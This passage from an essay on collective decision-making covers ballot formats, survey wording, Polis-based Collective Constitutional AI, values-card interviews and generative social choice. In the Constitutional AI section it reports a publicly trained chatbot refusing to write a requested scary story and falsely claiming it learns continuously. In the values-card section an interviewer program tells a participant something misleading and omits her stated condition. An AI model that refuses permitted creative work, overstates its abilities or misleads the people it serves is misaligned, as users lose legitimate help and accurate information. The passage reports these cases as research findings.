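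The guarantee weakens if the town has to accept or reject each site as it becomes available. Ghasemi and colleagues show that with three sites, the best deterministic guarantee worsens from 3 to √13, or about 3.6.

### Marked intensities and noisy voters

An obvious remedy is to let voters say which of their preferences are strong. In an example from *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar et al., 2026), Alice mildly prefers pizza to steak and steak to a burger. Bob, a vegetarian, might submit the same ranking, although pizza is the only one of the three he can eat. On a ballot with intensities, he could mark his preference for pizza over steak as strong.

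They study this ballot using distances. A preference between neighbouring options in a ranking is strong if the nearer option is at most α times as far away as the other, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If voters mark every strong preference and no others, a missing mark is informative too, and a rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. The improvement can be small, since no rule can guarantee a ratio below about 2.88 when α is ½ and there are ten options. The guarantee is much better when every voter's first mark comes near the top of their ranking.

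If voters may leave strong preferences unmarked, the guarantee goes back to 3, because they might not mark anything. A council can't observe the distances in voters' heads, so it would probably have to make marking voluntary. It should still use any marks voters make. Abbaszadeh and colleagues show that, for the same ten options, ignoring voluntary marks can increase the loss by a factor of at least 2.8.

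Another group of results casts doubt on the assumption that people rank options without error. In the usual analysis, plurality rule, which ignores most of a ranking, oddly does better than the Borda rule and Copeland's rule, which use all of it. Copeland's rule elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests. Suppose 99 voters divide equally between three favourites, but all put the same fourth option second. Borda and Copeland both elect this compromise. If voters care only about their favourites, the compromise is worth nothing to anyone and the distortion is infinite, but it is by far the best choice if they like it as much as their favourites.

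In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) assume that voters rank options partly at random, and more so when the options differ little in value to them. A voter ranks x above y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where a higher β means less randomness. Under this assumption, voters who saw no value in the compromise would not all have put it second.

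The same assumption reverses the result between a and b. If β is 5, each of the 51 lukewarm voters ranks a first with probability 0.525, while each of the other 49 ranks b first with probability 0.993. On average, b beats a by about 73 votes to 27. These vote shares nearly match the two options' shares of welfare, although no ballot records how strongly anyone feels.

Alipour and Goyal prove that, in large elections, the distortion of both Borda and Copeland is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). For β = 5, this bound is about 5.1, however many options there are. The distortion of plurality rule, however, can grow with the number of options until it reaches the order of e^β.

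This helps only if people with weak preferences vote almost at random and independently. If all 51 lukewarm voters follow the same party's recommendation, option a wins 51 to 49, and the ballots again don't show how little its supporters care.

### Values without a utility

All these calculations assign every voter a utility for every option. Bo's prohibition and Carla's inability to compare must be converted to numbers first, so distortion measures the loss of information about intensity, but not about constraints or incomparability. A ballot could have a distortion of 1, the best possible score, even if it recorded none of Bo's reasons.

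Using this measure also means assuming that the town should maximize total welfare. A resident who thinks 51 people should prevail over 49, no matter how much the 49 care, would see no loss in the example. Distortion also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real voters resemble the ones in these examples.

### Ballots tested on voters

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) held a mock participatory budgeting vote in which 180 students in Zurich divided 60,000 francs among 24 projects, most adapted from proposals in a real city vote. The students could earn up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much of the money went to projects they had chosen. Each student voted on the same projects in six formats, always in the same order.

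| Format | Possible messages | Average number of projects supported |
|---|---|---|
| Approve any number | 16.8 million | 10.6 |
| Approve exactly five | 42,504 | 5.0 |
| Divide 5 points | 98,280 | 3.5 |
| Divide 10 points | 92.6 million | 5.2 |
| Choose five and rank them | 5.1 million | 5.0 |
| Divide 10 points among the same five | 6.3 million | 4.7 |

The students rated each format for ease and for how well it captured their preferences, and ranked the six by how strongly they would recommend them to a city. They recommended the last two formats in the table most strongly. They also rated these two, along with dividing 10 points among all the projects, highly for capturing their preferences. Unlimited approval was the easiest format but came last in the recommendations, even though it allows more than three times as many messages as ranking five projects. The usual complaint was that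 it gave voters no way to set priorities. So the number of messages a format allows is a poor guide to whether people can express what matters to them.

Yang and colleagues also checked which rating predicted a student's recommendations. Expressiveness had a coefficient of 0.89, so one extra point for expressiveness went with a recommendation almost a full place higher. The coefficient for ease was 0.006, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

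Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They recruited about 1,800 people online, assigned each person one of six formats, and had them vote on 10 or 20 projects. People who approved up to a fixed number of projects finished fastest. They also gave their format the highest ratings for ease and expressiveness, and on expressiveness it clearly beat dividing 100 points. This is surprising, because you can work out which projects a voter would have approved from how she divided her points.

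The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The online participants had seen only one format, so they couldn't know what another would have let them express, and Fairstein and colleagues suspect that some confused expressiveness with ease. The Zurich students could compare formats, but the two they liked best came at the end, when they knew their own preferences better. The detailed formats in Zurich were also less demanding, since ranking five projects is much less work than ranking twenty, and dividing ten points is easier than dividing a hundred. Together, the experiments suggest that voters like to show priorities among a few favourites and dislike evaluating the whole list.

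Some of the extra detail may also be unreliable. In Zurich, 34 per cent of the students gave at least one project fewer points than a project they had just ranked below it. Only 41 per cent approved the same five projects that they ranked, though another 36 per cent changed just one. In the online experiment, people who had divided 100 points did worst on questions about the vote they had just cast.

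The format can also change what people support. When the Zurich students divided five points, they typically gave 60 per cent to projects in their own district, and the same share to their favourite category. They spread their support more widely when they approved projects instead. A council that switches to points may therefore get votes that are more detailed but also more concentrated on voters' own districts and favourite categories.

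### Which projects get the money

A different ballot matters less if the town funds the same projects anyway. Both experiments tested whether it would, using two counting rules. The greedy rule funds the projects with the most votes or points until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

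In Zurich, the ballot format hardly changed the outcome, except under unlimited approval, and it made less difference than the counting rule. Yang and colleagues counted the projects funded under only one of two formats, then averaged the counts across all pairs of formats and several budgets. The average was 1.69 for the greedy rule and 1.13 for equal shares. Replacing one project with another counts as a difference of two, so changing the format amounted to less than one replacement on average.

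The effect was larger in the online experiment. Under the greedy rule, the funded projects often depended on the ballot format, whereas under equal shares they stayed almost the same. Different people used each format, so differences between the groups may explain some of the variation under the greedy rule. Equal shares also rarely funded expensive projects. Fairstein and colleagues suspect this was because the rule treated approval of a cheap project as equal in value to approval of an expensive one. A rule with a strong bias towards cheap projects would choose similar ones whatever ballot people used, so the stable results under equal shares aren't proof of accuracy.

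Voters don't always like the formats that do best in theory. Earlier work had found that threshold approval, in which voters approve every project they value above a set amount, had the strongest worst-case guarantees of the formats it compared. But online participants took a long time to use it and rated it less expressive than ordinary approval. Those guarantees depend on voters being able to tell which projects they value above the threshold.

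### Rating values or ranking them

Survey researchers have compared formats using values instead of projects. The US General Social Survey has long asked people which qualities are most desirable in a child, from a list of 13 that includes honesty, obedience and an interest in how and why things happen. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, used an experiment in the 1980 survey that randomly assigned respondents to one of two methods. Some ranked the qualities by picking the three most important and the three least important, as well as the single most and least important. Others rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

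Alwin and Krosnick found that both methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but gave different results for which values went together in individual people. A researcher could use either method to learn what Americans valued most, but might get a different answer from each about whether parents who prize obedience care less about curiosity.

The choice of format affects how values appear to be related. In a ranking, moving one value up moves another down. If a list contained only obedience and curiosity, the two would look like opposites even among parents who prized both. Ratings create the reverse problem because some people rate everything highly, which makes all the values appear positively correlated.

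*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a methodological report on the same experiment, notes that ratings tend to bunch at the desirable end of the scale. Someone who marks all 13 qualities "extremely important" reveals nothing about her priorities, even though the rating form in principle allows 1.2 billion different answers and the ranking form only 308,880. The report also cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating, and an earlier study in which ratings predicted other answers somewhat better than rankings did. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also argues that ratings are the more valid measure, so neither method is clearly better.

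### The case for simple ballots

Simple ballots take less effort, and effort matters more in an election than in an experiment, where the organisers pay people to finish. Fairstein and colleagues cite participatory budgeting turnouts of 1 to 3 per cent in Chicago and as little as 0.1 per cent in Germany. The Zurich finding that ease did not affect recommendations comes from university students who had already agreed to take part, so it is weak evidence about residents who would give up halfway through a complicated ballot. If the format drives those residents away, none of their preferences are counted.

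Another worry is that voters would exaggerate. Suppose the 100 voters in the example could divide one point between a and b in any proportion. If everyone were honest, b would win by 73.99 to 26.01. But if the 51 who slightly prefer a all gave it their whole point, a would win by 51 to 49, so the more complicated ballot would produce the same result as a show of hands. If only a few of the 51 exaggerated, b would still win, but those few would have more influence than their honest neighbours.

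Ebadian and colleagues discuss lottery rules that give each option points for its place in every ranking, then draw the winner with a probability proportional to its points. Under these rules, no voter can gain by misreporting her ranking, but an option that almost everyone dislikes can occasionally win.

A single vote also gives everyone visibly equal influence. With scores from 0 to 10, a resident who gives the park 10 and the dam 0 shifts the difference between them by ten points, while one who gives them 6 and 5 shifts it by one. That is fair if the first resident cares ten times as much, but not if he just likes using the ends of the scale. The survey report warns of the same problem between groups, since one group may rate everything more highly than another. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating, but that does not help with people who spread their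 scores more widely.

Equal votes also have a drawback, because they let the 51 lukewarm voters defeat the 49 who care most. A council can reduce this problem only by trusting residents' reports of how strongly they feel. That trust is easier to justify when residents are choosing park benches than when some could lose their homes to a reservoir and others have every reason to exaggerate how much they want it.

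## What survives when people vote on short statements of value?

The voters in those experiments chose among options that somebody else had written. People who write their own statements can raise concerns that no organiser thought of, and they can include a reason or a condition. Bo could write that the town must never build on graves, and Eli could write that it should build the dam only if it rehouses the families. But a council with a thousand statements still has to turn them into a decision, and it can lose some of their content at every step.

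### Open and closed questions

Survey researchers call a question closed when respondents pick an answer from a list, and open when they answer in their own words. In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared the two on national samples of Americans. They used split-ballot experiments, in which researchers give comparable groups different forms of a question and compare the answers (Kalton and Schuman, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, 1982).

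Schuman and Presser's book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* reports on a question about what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5 per cent chose it. When people had to come up with their own answer, only 4.6 per cent gave an answer of that kind. Whether most Americans or hardly any appear to put independence of mind first therefore depends on whether the question lists it as an option.

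It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. The list may have reminded people of something they cared about but would not have thought to mention, or it may have just given them an attractive phrase. Kalton and Schuman point out that an opinion has no true value that researchers could look up elsewhere. A split-ballot experiment can therefore show that answers depend on the form of the question, but it usually can't show which form is better.

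The form of a question can also affect who seems to hold a value. Schuman and Presser (1977) found in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* that the choice between open and closed questions may change how answers correlate with education.

Open questions have their own problems. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's work notes that open questions collect a much wider range of answers, but that somebody then has to sort these into categories and may misread them. The wording of an open question can also steer people without anyone noticing. Schuman and Presser did not find strong evidence that open questions are better, but they still thought it would be a serious mistake to give them up, partly because a follow-up "why" shows what people meant by a closed answer.

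Popular phrases especially need that follow-up. The Institute for Family Studies reports in *What Parents Mean by “Think for Yourself”* that nearly all American parents want their children to think for themselves, but that they don't all mean the same thing by it.

Small changes of wording matter too. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54 per cent said yes. He asked others whether it should allow such speeches, and only 25 per cent said yes. Support for a ban was therefore just over half with the first wording and about three quarters with the second. Schuman and Presser found a similar gap in the 1970s, according to Effortmark, although by then far fewer people wanted a ban. When participants write the statements that others vote on, support for a prohibition may depend on whether the writer chose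 "forbid" or "allow".

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Polis is an online platform on which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used a modified version to let members of the public propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial and identifies many of the points where the researchers had to use their own judgment.

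The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had produced a lot of spam. They supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

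| Step | What remained | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Researchers |
| Selection by votes | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas | Participants' votes, with a cut-off set by the researchers |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Researchers |

The researchers removed about three quarters of the statements during moderation. Most of the reasons were ordinary, such as duplication, nonsense and abuse, and they rewrote unclear statements where they could. But they also removed proposals that training could not carry out. One participant, for example, wanted the AI to report illegal activity, which the chatbot had no means of doing. That was a good reason to leave the proposal out of the training rules, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the vote, since nobody can now tell how many people would have agreed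 with it.

The software then sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. The researchers scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Here each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group would agree with the statement. A statement supported by 90 per cent of each group scores 0.81. If 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other support it, it scores 0.27. One group was nearly twice as large as the other, so if the larger group was the one with 90 per cent support, about 69 per cent of all participants would agree with this second statement, and it would pass an ordinary majority vote. The formula is therefore considerably stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process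 "a kind of rule by the majority".

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85 per cent in each. Anthropic's constitution, its existing list of principles for its models, contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers went down the ranking until they had the same number, so that the two lists would be comparable in training. They didn't base the cut-off on a view about how much agreement a rule ought to have. More than half of the 275 statements fell below it.

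Two directly opposed statements failed because neither had enough support across the groups. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other, personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Yet the final list includes both encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy. People could agree that both mattered, and the procedure kept that agreement but dropped every view about which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

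### Bans that became comparisons

The researchers merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. They then had to adapt the results to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model uses a written principle to choose between two draft answers, and its choices guide the training. Most principles therefore begin "Choose the response that". They tried to change as little as possible, but some changes affect the meaning.

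| What participants proposed | What the model should choose | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI should never control humans | The response least likely to control, rule or lead humans | A ban became a comparison |
| Never sexually harass | The response users are least likely to view as sexual harassment | The test became how users see it |
| Show concern for all, offer no opinions, stick with facts | The response that keeps closest to facts rather than opinion | Concern for all disappeared |
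| Be fair (one statement); be fair and impartial (another) | The most fair and impartial response | Fairness now comes with impartiality |
| Never give information without being very confident that it is valid | The response least likely to give information without high confidence | The condition survived, but "never" did not |

The first row matters most for a value like Bo's. If both draft answers break a ban, a comparison still selects one of them, and if neither does, the choice may depend on tiny differences in how close they come to breaking it. Only two of the 75 principles keep an outright prohibition alongside the comparison, against choosing answers that show people how to harm themselves or that help with unlawful acts.

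The fourth row would trouble Dev, who would call it fair but not impartial to give the riverside families more say. The researchers treated the longer statement as including the shorter one. It probably does for most purposes, but anyone who voted for fairness and against impartiality would find both in the result.

Three researchers merged the statements independently and settled their differences by consensus, which guards against one person's mistakes. But participants did not vote on the merged versions, so this process can't show whether people who agreed with the original statements would also have agreed with the merged ones.

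### Reasons, conditions and strength of feeling

A Polis participant can state a reason for her rule, but if she wants the rule to win, the scoring gives her an incentive to leave the reason out. Suppose 90 per cent of each group would agree that the AI should protect privacy, but only 60 per cent of those people accept her reason for it. If she submits the rule alone, it scores 0.81 and survives. If she includes the reason, and everyone who rejects it withholds agreement, support falls to 54 per cent in each group and the score falls to 0.29. None of the 75 principles contains the word "because".

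Conditions survive somewhat better, if the writer includes them in the statement. One surviving principle is that the model should ask for clarification if it is unsure what the question is. But a voter who agrees with someone else's statement only under a certain condition can't add that condition to her vote. She has to submit a rival version and hope that enough people see it, though many wouldn't, since the average participant voted on about one in seven of the surviving statements.

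Votes on conditional statements can also be hard to interpret. Suppose Eli's neighbours voted on his statement that the town should build the dam only if it rehouses the families. People who want the dam could agree, but so could people who oppose the dam and want to protect the families if it is built anyway. The council would see broad agreement and might take it as support for the dam.

The score doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, since every "agree" counts the same. Huang and colleagues note that they weighted all statements equally, even though some principles probably mattered more to people than others. Schuman and Presser thought such differences mattered in politics. They found that opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to act on their views, and so had more influence than their numbers would suggest.

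The "pass" button improves on a ballot that forces people to choose. When Schuman and Presser asked whether the courts were too harsh on criminals or not harsh enough, 6.8 per cent of people said unprompted that they did not know. When the question offered "not enough information to say", 29 per cent chose it. Polis records passes separately from disagreements, but group-aware consensus, the rule used to select statements, counts only agreement, so a pass lowers a statement's score just as a disagreement does.

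Huang and colleagues concluded from the votes that participants mostly agreed about how AI should behave. Their polarisation index runs from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when agreement and disagreement are evenly split, and the median statement scored only 0.25. Some of this agreement must be genuine, since most people do want a chatbot to be truthful, but some probably came from vague wording. For example, few people would likely vote against the principle that tells the model to choose the response with the most good qualities.

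### A model trained on the public's principles

Anthropic trained one model on the public's list and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. On a standard test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with an especially large improvement on disability. The public's list included a principle about people with disabilities that the company's list lacked, so a concern from a participant's statement may have survived into the model's behaviour.

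More surprisingly, the public model's answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, following the public's principles about being unbiased. This needn't be a failure, since people who hold opinions may well want a model that has none, but it does mean that a model can follow the public's principles without answering as the public would.

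Brief principles also affected cases their writers may not have considered. One principle was to choose the least scary response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other model wrote one. Whoever submitted that principle may have been worried about threatening machines and had no objection to scary fiction. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, while the other model said that it did not change with new experiences. Training seems to have led the public model to claim the ability people wanted without giving it that ability.

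These are single examples that the researchers selected because the models differed. The researchers had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its principles.

### Values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to using statements like these at all. They say that some comments in the Polis trial were policies, some were goals, and others were vague hopes. Agreeing with the same comment doesn't show that two people share a value. Klingefjord et al. propose an alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, which replaces the short statement with an interview.

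The study recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions for a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021. Participants said what the chatbot should consider in its answer. An interviewer program based on the language model GPT-4 then asked what they themselves paid attention to in similar choices, and sometimes asked for a story from their lives or an example of someone they admired.

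The program used the conversation to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary, and a list of things to attend to. The participant could ask for changes. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of criteria that people often use together in a certain kind of choice and regard as part of living well rather than as a mere means. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion belongs on a card.

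The best argument for cards is that they distinguish values that share a name. One person who values honesty may take care to separate facts from speculation. Another watches for ways her listener could misunderstand her, and a third tries to say what he really feels even when it is risky. All three would agree with the statement that AI should be honest, so Polis would record three identical votes. The same people would produce three different cards, each a better guide than that statement to how a chatbot should act.

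Cards also connect values to contexts, which a vote on a general principle does not. A value can win for advising someone in distress without applying to the chatbot's answers to homework questions. This might help Eli, whose support for the dam depends on circumstances. But a language model, not the participants, wrote these short context descriptions, based on the three questions. A participant's own condition therefore counted as a context only if the model had happened to generate a matching one.

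### Which value is wiser?

About 97 per cent of participants finished with a card, which would make roughly 485 cards, but the final collection had 85. When a new card closely resembled an existing one, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it represented what she cared about. Checking with participants this way is a clear improvement on merging statements after the vote, and 95 per cent said that the merged card represented them well.

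A language model then wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another. For example, a parent who used to instil discipline might come to think that sparking a child's curiosity leads more reliably to the same sense of achievement. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser, rather than voting on which values they liked. When a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second in that context. The 85 cards and 100 arrows form what they call a moral graph.

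Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the cards with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. A card gains more from an arrow that comes from a highly ranked card. If some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also helps D. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

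The researchers think the method can find expertise without appointing experts in advance. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These participants' most common card was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. The result is encouraging, although it concerns one card on one topic, and the card came from only 22 per cent of those 60 interviews.

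The stories are a weak point. The program wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants heard the case for moving in one direction but not the other. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story could sway people and that more work is needed to measure this. Showing half of the participants the reverse story would be a good start. There were also few votes per arrow. If 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 per arrow.

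The graph records disagreement better than the Polis list does, because it can leave two values unranked where participants found neither wiser. Carla would have a place in such a graph. But the researchers ignored one small cycle when ranking the cards. They also say their process cannot resolve questions that are really about who wins and who loses, and suggest voting or separate models for those.

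### Feeling represented

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. After seeing their card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89 per cent thought its final position was fair. For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, one on the earlier trial's question about rules for a chatbot and the other on the abortion question. The interviews scored higher than the Polis exercises on every question the researchers considered relevant.

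Approval matters if the aim is a process the public will accept, but it is much weaker evidence that the cards preserved what people valued. Most of the session, which typically lasted 15 minutes, was an interview in which a program asked people about their lives and thanked them for their answers. Anybody might feel better represented after that than after clicking "agree" 40 times, whatever the program wrote on the card. The survey can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the attention. In a stronger test, strangers would predict a participant's choices in new cases, some using her card and others using her votes.

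Nor could participants judge how a chatbot would behave with their values, because the researchers had not yet trained one on the graph.

Another result has two readings. To see whether cards would apply beyond the question that prompted them, the researchers asked participants which values would be wise to use for the question they had picked. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from the other two questions 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. But if a card about abortion suits a question about homework just as well, it may not be as specific to its context as they hoped. (The program had selected cards that resembled the participant's own, which probably made them look relevant too.)

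### What a card leaves out

The cards use a definition of a value that excludes goals, rules and slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues chose this definition because they believe that many conflicts occur between slogans, and that people on opposite sides can often respect each other's underlying values. When a participant offers a rule, the program may therefore ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable.

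Some people can say what good their rule promotes, and their answer may be more informative than the rule. But asking for that good assumes that rules exist to promote something else, and a constraint like Bo's does not. If an interviewer kept asking him for the underlying good, Bo would either refuse to answer or name a different value.

A transcript in the paper shows this happening. A Christian woman says that the girl in the question should not have an abortion, because it would be murder. The program asks about her own life and her faith, and she describes how her views have changed since college and says she turns to the Bible for guidance. It then offers her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the chatbot should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card leaves out her prohibition on abortion, so a user whose religion permits abortion could receive the opposite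 advice under it.

She accepts the card for Christians, but says that encouraging people of other faiths to follow those faiths would violate her own. The program tells her that the card applies only to her and would not guide conversations with all users. This is misleading at best, since the purpose of the exercise was to build a shared guide for a model. She refuses again. The program asks whether the card is accurate for her own conversations with the chatbot, and she answers "Yes but only with fellow Christians." It thanks her for submitting her value and ends the interview without adding her condition to the card.

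Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it turned the most ideological answer to the abortion question into something more personal. They also found no correlation between how ideological people's first answers were and how well represented they felt. There is a case for their view, since in her first message she told a chatbot what to conclude, and the interview brought out experiences that could help it talk to somebody in her position. But she stated a prohibition and a condition, repeated the condition twice, and neither survived. One transcript can't show how often this happened.

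Cards and principles also leave different amounts of judgment to the model. A list of principles that includes both helpfulness and harmlessness leaves the model to settle every conflict between them. A card gives more guidance about what to look for, but the model must still recognise the context, pick the card, and judge what counts as, for example, an opportunity to support someone's autonomy. So whoever chooses the format also decides how much of the reasoning people can read and discuss, and how much the model supplies from habits it learned elsewhere. A chatbot might give wise answers with either format, partly because of those habits.

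### After the trials

Anthropic announced the results of the Polis trial in October 2023, and both papers appeared in 2024. The models they used are now several generations old. A current model would probably conduct a better interview and might detect an unrecorded condition. But much of what the two procedures left out was due to the researchers' cut-off for consensus and their definition of a value, which a newer model would not change.

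The Polis trial directly affected at least one product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respect for disability rights from the public's list. The Collective Intelligence Project went on to run Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that ask people in many countries about AI. Klingefjord and colleagues reported in their paper that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph.

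*Chain of Alignment* (2024) later addressed some of the gaps by having the public agree on objectives and experts write the detailed rules for achieving them. The public doesn't have to draft rules for situations they know little about, but experts must decide what a broad objective implies in a hard case.

*C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained with Constitutional AI follow each principle. In its tests, such models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. More than half of the public's list encourages good qualities, so models may follow those principles less well.

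In August 2025 OpenAI published a larger exercise called Collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the results with the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two differed. Unlike in the Polis trial, participants could give reasons and react to actual answers, but OpenAI still decided which resulting proposals to adopt.

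## Does machine reading of free text remove the need for a common format?

People in those trials wrote in their own words, but their words ended up as votes or as cards with a fixed layout. A language model can read thousands of letters, so a town might hope to do without a ballot. Bo would write that nobody may build on graves, Carla would write that she can't compare the park with the untouched bank, and software would work out how to use both letters. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for using text-processing methods in collective decisions. One reason to use text, according to *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026), is that an overall rating doesn't record which features of a thing people liked or disliked.

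But researchers tend to go back to fixed answers when they have to count. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that used language models to simulate how people think and behave. Only 11 included any free text, and only four relied mainly on it when evaluating results.

### Writing a slate of statements

In the 2016 Brexit referendum, British voters could choose only between leaving the European Union and the status quo. Intermediate options couldn't win, even if more people would have supported them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues designed a process in which a language model writes new options and predicts what each person would think of them.

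The process uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query, Disc(i, α), predicts the rating uᵢ(α) that person i would give statement α. A generative query, Gen(S, r), requests the statement whose r-th highest rating within a group S is as high as possible. The statement needs to please only one person if r is 1, but must be tolerable to everyone if r is the size of the group.

Suppose 100 residents have written letters and the council wants five statements, each standing for 20 people.

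1. The model writes a statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible.
2. The algorithm adds it to the slate and removes the 20 residents who would rate it highest.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 residents, then 60, and so on, until the slate has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that, if the queries are perfect, the slate has a property they call balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n people lacks this property if, for some statement α and some rating θ, at least n/k people each rate α at θ or higher but rate the statement assigned to them below θ.

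To prove this, suppose at least 20 residents would all rate some statement 5 or higher, and consider the first round in which any of them leaves the pool. They are all still in the pool when that round starts, so the model could pick that statement, whose 20th-highest rating is at least 5. The statement it does pick has a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so the 20 people who leave in that round all rate it 5 or higher. They include at least one member of the group, who is therefore satisfied.

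The guarantee covers only that one member, however, and the other 19 may do worse. If only 15 residents share Bo's view about graves, they have no claim to a statement. The guarantee also requires a model that can read enough letters at once. If it could read only 16 of the 100 at a time, no process could guarantee this kind of representation in every case, however many queries it made. The problem is less serious if opinions vary in a limited number of ways, because the model can then read random samples whose size need not grow with the population.

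### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to answer four open questions about abortion and sum up their position in three sentences. Participants also rated how well each of five sample statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained their ratings. Each participant wrote between 124 and 1,324 words.

To test the predictions, the researchers hid one rating at a time and had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate it from everything else the participant had submitted. The estimates were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The figure was still 83.3 per cent when both ratings were of the same statement, so the model's accuracy didn't come only from predicting which statements were popular.

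The process then produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written in a single attempt after reading all the original answers. For each slate of five, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. With the slate from the full process, 84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, and one felt less than "well" represented. With the single-attempt slate, the figures were 78 and three.

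So the process works, but asking a capable model for five varied statements works nearly as well. Abortion may also be an easy subject, because the main positions are familiar and a model has presumably seen many versions of each.

A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. A statement enters the slate only if its supporters' share of the population is at least as large as its share of the words. The theory also covers queries that return inaccurate results.

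Suppose the town has 100 residents and a limit of 100 words, so that a statement needs one supporter per word. "Build the dam" then needs three supporters, while "Build the dam only if the town first rehouses the displaced families" needs 12. But the algorithm tries high ratings before low ones and long statements before short ones, so if 12 people share Eli's condition, it has a good chance of being included in full.

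### The Habermas Machine

A slate describes a range of opinion without resolving the disagreement. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024, looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a group first writes an opinion. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine produces four winners this way, and the members then rank those four themselves (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, 2026). Members also write critiques, which the machine uses to revise the statement (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2024).

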